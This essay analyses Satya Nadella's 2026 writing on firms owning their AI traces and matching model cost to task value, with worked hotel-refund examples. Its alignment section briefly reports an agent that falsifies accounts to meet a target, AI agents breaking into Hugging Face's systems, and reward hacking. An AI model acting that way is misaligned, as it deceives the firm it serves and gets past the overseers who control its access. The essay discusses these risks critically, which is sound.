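The most common objection is that the argument suits Microsoft. Battelle remarked that Nadella's new architecture would, conveniently, have all firms rely on companies like Microsoft. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* adds a defensive motive: if the value from business AI went only to a few labs, Microsoft would depend too heavily on them. In July, The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* made the sharper charge that Microsoft had helped build the trap Nadella was warning about.

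Several of these critics still think Nadella has a point. Unhyped AI calls the risk real. In *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, Ojha makes fun of a Microsoft chief executive discovering the virtues of ecosystems, but concludes that he "is probably right". A company that feared the labs for selfish reasons would have good reason to study how they might take its customers' value.

Self-interest shows more clearly in what Nadella leaves out. He writes that he grew up with an ethos in which platforms enable more value than they capture. Battelle calls this the Gates Line, after Microsoft's co-founder. But a platform's owner can also turn on the businesses that build on it. Microsoft did so in the 1990s to Netscape, which made a web browser for Windows, and American courts later ruled that Microsoft had broken competition law. Nadella directs his warning about suppliers who learn from their customers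 at the makers of models, but it would apply equally to a platform that holds its customers' traces.

Microsoft could address much of this by giving customers a contractual right to take their traces and trained models elsewhere in a usable form. PPC Land noted that the July essay names no Microsoft product or contract clause that would put the trust boundary into effect.

### The people whose knowledge it is

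Battelle also objects that Nadella applies his argument to firms but not to individuals. He would sign the June essay if it said "the individual" wherever it says "the firm". The hotel chain's token capital comes largely from its managers' corrections. The manager who knew about the conference every March has put that judgment into a system that the chain owns, and it stays there when she leaves. She revealed her knowledge to do her job and her employer learned from it, so Nadella's paradox also applies between employee and employer.

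The chain does pay her, and employers have always written down what their staff know. But a manual on refunds still needed a manager to apply it, and the agent may not need one. If firms deserve a say over what suppliers learn from them, employees seem to deserve a say over what firms learn from them. A firm could at least tell staff when it trains an agent on their corrections, and share some of the gain.

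Nadella answers that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows, because people set the goals and notice what matters. SmarterX replies on its company blog that people may well drive the value, but that firms will probably need fewer of them. Both could be right. If the chain goes from twelve refund managers to three, each of the three may be worth more to it than before, as Nadella says, but the other nine would not benefit.

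Michael Feldstein, who writes about education, is more sympathetic. In e-Literate's *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026), he calls the June essay "deep and subtle" and takes its central idea to be that companies exist to learn. He thinks this gives some substance to the hope that AI will augment people rather than replace them. But he also finds it in tension with keeping humans in the lead and thinks it needs additions.

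The refund agent lends some support to Feldstein's reading. Nadella accepts that a firm can hand over a task or even a whole job, but not its learning. If nobody at the chain handles refunds any more, then in a few years nobody will have the judgment to correct the agent, and the loop will rely on old decisions while guests and their reasons for cancelling change. So the chain has a selfish reason to keep some managers in practice and train new ones, though it could probably do that with far fewer managers than it employs now.

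## How much AI a task is worth: the essay of December 2026

A firm that owns its evals and traces, as Nadella recommended in the summer, still has to decide how good a model to pay for. "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence" is about that decision. In it Nadella distinguishes building intelligence, which makers of frontier models do, from building *with* intelligence, which any firm can do. The first frontier is about what AI can do at its limit, and the second, which he calls the cost-to-outcome frontier, is about what people can achieve with it "and at what cost".

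The cost-to-outcome frontier is the lowest cost at which the AI now available can produce a particular result, such as the right decision on 98% of the hotel chain's refund requests. Nadella thinks the race on this frontier has hardly begun, and that advancing the first frontier without this one would be like building a "railroad to nowhere".

He also wants somebody to be able to verify the result, and describes any use of AI without a clear path to an outcome as "a cost, not an asset". Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business*, highlighted this line for finance chiefs, who increasingly watch how many tokens their teams use. Requiring a verifiable result works well for refunds but is too strict for some other work. The analyst's report on the Birmingham warehouse could be worth a great deal, but nobody will know whether the advice was good until the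 warehouse has been open for a few years. Her firm would have to rely on a rougher check, such as whether the rent is right.

### Stigler's rule

Nadella borrows his reasoning from the economist George Stigler, who asked in 1961 how much information a buyer should look for. Each search costs something, and on average each saves less than the one before. The buyer should stop when the next search would cost more than it is likely to save.

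Suppose shops sell the same camera at prices spread evenly from $100 to $200, and the buyer decides in advance how many shops to ask. After *n* searches, the expected lowest price in dollars is 100 + 100/(*n* + 1).

| Searches | Expected lowest price | Saved by the last search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150.00 | – |
| 2 | $133.33 | $16.67 |
| 3 | $125.00 | $8.33 |
| 4 | $120.00 | $5.00 |

If each search costs $6, the third is worth making and the fourth isn't, so the buyer stops at three.

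Under the same rule, a buyer should sometimes search a lot. If prices ran from $100 to $300, every saving would double and the buyer should ask five shops. Someone buying ten cameras at the original prices should ask twelve. If a search cost only $2, even someone buying one camera should ask six.

### The rule applied to models

Nadella wants firms to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", but he doesn't work through an example, so the numbers here are invented. A small model costs $0.01 a task and is right 95% of the time. A large one costs $0.50 and is right 98% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the small model costs $10 and makes 50 errors, while the large one costs $500 and makes 20. The large model costs $490 more and avoids 30 errors, so it is worth using only if an error costs the firm more than about $16.33.

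The hotel chain should use the small model if a wrong refund takes a clerk five minutes to fix, and the large one if it loses the chain a guest who spends $200 a year. The rule doesn't favour small models as such, and its threshold changes with prices. If the large model's price fell to $0.10 a task, the threshold would drop to $3, and many more tasks would justify using it.

The chain could do even better by using both models. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests are hard, that the small model gets 40 of those wrong and the large one 10, and that either model gets 10 of the 900 easy requests wrong. If the chain sends only the hard requests to the large model, it pays $59 and still has only 20 errors. This lowers the cost of a 98% success rate from fifty cents a request to about six, which is what it means to advance the cost-to-outcome frontier.

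But the chain needs a way to recognise the hard requests. If half of them went to the small model by mistake, the errors would rise from 20 to 35. The comparison with Stigler is also weakest here, because a shopper sees each price straight away, whereas the chain may not learn that a refund decision was wrong until the guest complains, if they ever do.

Even the threshold of $16.33 is imprecise, because a test on 500 old requests could easily measure a true gap of three percentage points between the models as one point or five. The calculated threshold would then be $49 or about $10.

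### Nadella's three cases

A decision engine, a small, fast model that picks from a fixed set of options, is well suited to sorting requests by difficulty. Nadella writes that these models choose in milliseconds, at a fraction of the cost of a large language model, and that Microsoft and its customers use them to decide when to call a larger model and how much work it should do. In November, according to Constantin, Nadella called them the stored procedures of the intelligence era. A stored procedure is a short routine that a database keeps ready for other programs to call, so he seems to picture small, dependable parts inside ordinary software. The essay gives hardly any figures more precise than "milliseconds", and none for how often decision engines choose wrongly. In the hotel example, wrong choices could nearly double the errors.

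Nadella's next case is GitHub Copilot Fusion, which coordinates several models to write code. He says it matches a frontier model's results at a much lower cost, and that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, had just ranked it first on its coding agent index. This is the only one of the three cases for which he cites an outside measurement, but he gives neither the score nor the cost, and ranking first for results would not by itself show that Fusion is cheap. Coding also suits this approach unusually well, because a system can often run tests on a cheap model's code and call a stronger model if they fail, while a reply to an angry guest can't be tested so quickly.

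In the third case, the consumer goods company Unilever worked with Microsoft on a system for processing trade claims. These are typically requests from retailers for money that a manufacturer has promised them, such as payment for running a promotion. Unilever began with a frontier model, built a benchmark, and collected claims data and traces. It then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well as the frontier model on that benchmark "at a fraction of the cost", and kept control of the intellectual property.

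The order of the steps is instructive, but Nadella omits most of the figures needed to judge the savings, including the accuracy, the price per claim, the number of claims and the cost of the tuning. If the tuning cost $200,000 and saved $0.40 a claim, Unilever would need half a million claims to get its money back. It would also help to know whether Unilever kept the benchmark claims out of the tuning.

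A large saving is at least believable. In a September interview on the All-In podcast, reported in Chinese by 林 (2026) in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, a host compared the prices of a million output tokens from two companies. He put OpenAI's price at perhaps $50, more than eighty times the 60 cents or less for a new model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. These were the host's rough figures, and a cheaper model may need more tokens or more attempts to do the same job.

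### The five steps

Nadella turns the cases into a method:

1. Start from the outcome you want, not from the existing workflow. Use the most capable model you have to understand the work, find gaps in the surrounding software and information, and collect traces.
2. Write evals that measure business outcomes, and aim for reliability as well as capability.
3. Find the model that suits the outcome. It may be a small one, or ordinary software with a little AI where the task needs judgment.
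4. Route by difficulty, sending routine work to small models and hard or unusual cases to frontier models.
5. Keep repeating this, and check whether each round gives a better outcome or the same one at a lower cost.

A firm that does this can test a new frontier model on the day it comes out. Nadella imagines it adopting the model and dropping it two days later, after finding that a smaller one with better context does just as well. Estrada quotes Nadella's "true economic test", which is whether a firm can swap models to get higher quality or lower cost, and points out that being able to switch also helps a firm bargain with suppliers.

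Most firms would probably need more than two days, because somebody has to run the evals, read the failures and check that the new model hasn't broken anything the evals don't cover. Testing models is itself a search with a cost, so by Stigler's rule a chain that handles only a few thousand refunds a year should probably do it rarely.

Firms can also use the method to find new work worth doing, as well as to save money on existing work. Nadella argues that firms designed many workflows around the limits of human time and attention, and could now rethink them. In a line Estrada quotes, he writes that "work that was never worth doing starts to pay for itself". The hotel chain, for example, may check only one refund claim in fifty for fraud because each check takes a clerk ten minutes. If AI could do a check for five cents, the chain could sensibly spend more on AI and check every claim.

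### Is everyday office work saturated?

Nadella claims that extra model capability already adds little to many well-defined business tasks. "Tasks are getting saturated," he writes, and for much everyday office work the models are "already plenty capable". Constantin's report for The Next Web led with this claim. In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, for Windows Central, Hunt (2026) thought Nadella had a point and that the best AI for a reader's needs may already exist. The claim goes further than the model overhang of the first post, which was that people had yet to learn how to use what models could do. Nadella now claims that a stronger model would add little even for people who had learned.

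The claim is very plausible for short tasks with settled rules and a clear right answer. A model that is right on 98% of refunds can improve by at most two percentage points, and some of its errors may come from missing information. If nobody has recorded that a guest books forty rooms every March, even a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can't use that fact. Nadella remarks that processing a trade claim doesn't become more complex when a new frontier model comes out.

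Long tasks are different, because small errors add up. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and the agent can't correct its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the whole task correctly about 36% of the time, while a model that is right 99.5% of the time will do so about 78% of the time. The second model is more than twice as useful for this task, even though the two would look almost equally good on an eval of single steps.

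Rare, expensive errors are another exception, and an eval may not reveal them. Suppose the small model makes a $20,000 mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, and the large one once in every 2,000. The large model then saves $10 a task on average, far more than the extra 49 cents it costs. But the small model has about a 61% chance of getting through a 500-task test without making the mistake, in which case the chain would see two excellent scores and wrongly choose the small model.

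Some tasks also get harder because other people have better models. Nadella made this point about security at the DealBook Summit in New York, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*. He said anyone can now use AI to run what amounts to a persistent attacker that once required a state, and firms have to install fixes with no time to test them. A firm can't settle for last year's model if its attackers use newer ones. Even trade claims could get harder to handle if dishonest retailers began using AI to write convincing false ones.

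It is also hard to predict what a stronger model would make possible. Constantin reported that when Nadella explained in November why Claude Code had surprised Microsoft, he gave much of the credit to Anthropic's model and said that product designs have to change quickly when models improve in jumps. Someone who had tested coding assistants only on completing the next line might have concluded that there was little room left to improve on that task. The larger gain came from giving the AI a different and much bigger task.

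Nadella's first step is to begin with the most capable model available, even though a cheap model would do if the task is saturated. One reason is that the firm can't know the task is saturated until it has tried a stronger model and seen little improvement. The trial is also cheap compared with regular use. At the invented prices, 2,000 trial runs on the large model cost $1,000, whereas using it for a million refunds would cost $490,000 more than using the small one.

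So the advice is consistent with the claim but limits it. Firms that follow Nadella's method will still need frontier models to explore new work, produce traces and handle hard cases, but they may not need one for every refund. Hunt called the argument strong but convenient for the company that offers Copilot. This fits Nadella's remarks at DealBook, where, according to Constantin, he argued that Microsoft can follow behind the frontier with far less computing power.

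### Pacing and alignment

Nadella discusses safety briefly. He calls the debate about how fast to build stronger models "the right debate to have" because, he says, nobody yet understands how to scale models while keeping them safe and aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend. He thinks this matters more as models become capable in cybersecurity, cryptography and biology, where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them.

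He returns to alignment when he discusses office work. A firm that uses an extraordinarily capable but unaligned model for a routine job may take on more "insider risk", the security term for harm by someone with legitimate access. In the September interview published by 林, he gave the example of an agent told to improve a company's working capital, roughly the money tied up in its daily operations. The agent might falsify the accounts to hit its target.

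This gives firms a second reason not to use more AI than a task needs. But the risk also depends on what the model can access. A weak model that can change the payroll may be more dangerous than a strong one that can only read emails, and a dishonest guest may fool it more easily. Nadella's method also sends the highest-stakes work to the most capable models, where an unaligned one could do the most damage. A firm that routes by difficulty therefore needs its strictest permissions and closest monitoring on the hard cases, and should count the cost of these controls as part of the large model's price.

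Nadella had become more worried about alignment over the autumn. In September he compared misbehaving agents to software bugs. He said engineers have to stop and fix a database bug that loses data, and AI labs that find an equally serious problem should pause a release to fix it. 林 summarises this as the view that AI safety problems are just ordinary bugs, which overstates what Nadella said. Discussing an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Nadella distinguished ordinary mistakes, such as leaked passwords for software, from reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. He admitted that scientists don't yet fully understand reward hacking.

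The comparison with bugs is more useful for deciding when to stop than for working out how to make repairs. An engineer can usually trace lost data to a faulty piece of code and rewrite it, but a trained model has billions of parameters and no particular line that makes it cheat. Nadella more or less granted this in the same interview, when he agreed with a description of AI developers as raising intelligence, not manufacturing it.

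By October Nadella was saying that firms should treat models as insider threats and design their protections as if a model were already compromised. This comes from an X post of 10 October, which 凤凰网 reported in Chinese in *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026). The December essay probably links to the same post. Later that month he told the podcast 20VC that he used to expect alignment to take care of itself as models improved, but now thought it might be a harder problem of a different kind. Constantin reported that at DealBook in November Nadella said of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt," and wanted a ban on models whose reasoning people can't read.

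He did change his mind, but less than the contrast between "bugs" and "a world of hurt" suggests, because in September he already wanted outside testing, constant monitoring and readable reasoning. The change matters for the December essay because if alignment came automatically with capability, the strongest model would also be the safest, and the only reason to use a smaller one would be to save money.

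Nadella also praises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September on safety controls. It asks companies for strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but Microsoft did not sign (The Next Web, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*).

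Nadella says in the essay that he is glad of the accord, but he doesn't mention that Microsoft did not sign it. Constantin noted the missing signature in her report on the essay. The accord has no penalties or timeline, so Microsoft's absence is weak evidence of how carefully it tests its own models. But signing would have committed the company, at least publicly, to the kind of outside testing Nadella had advocated two weeks before the lunch.
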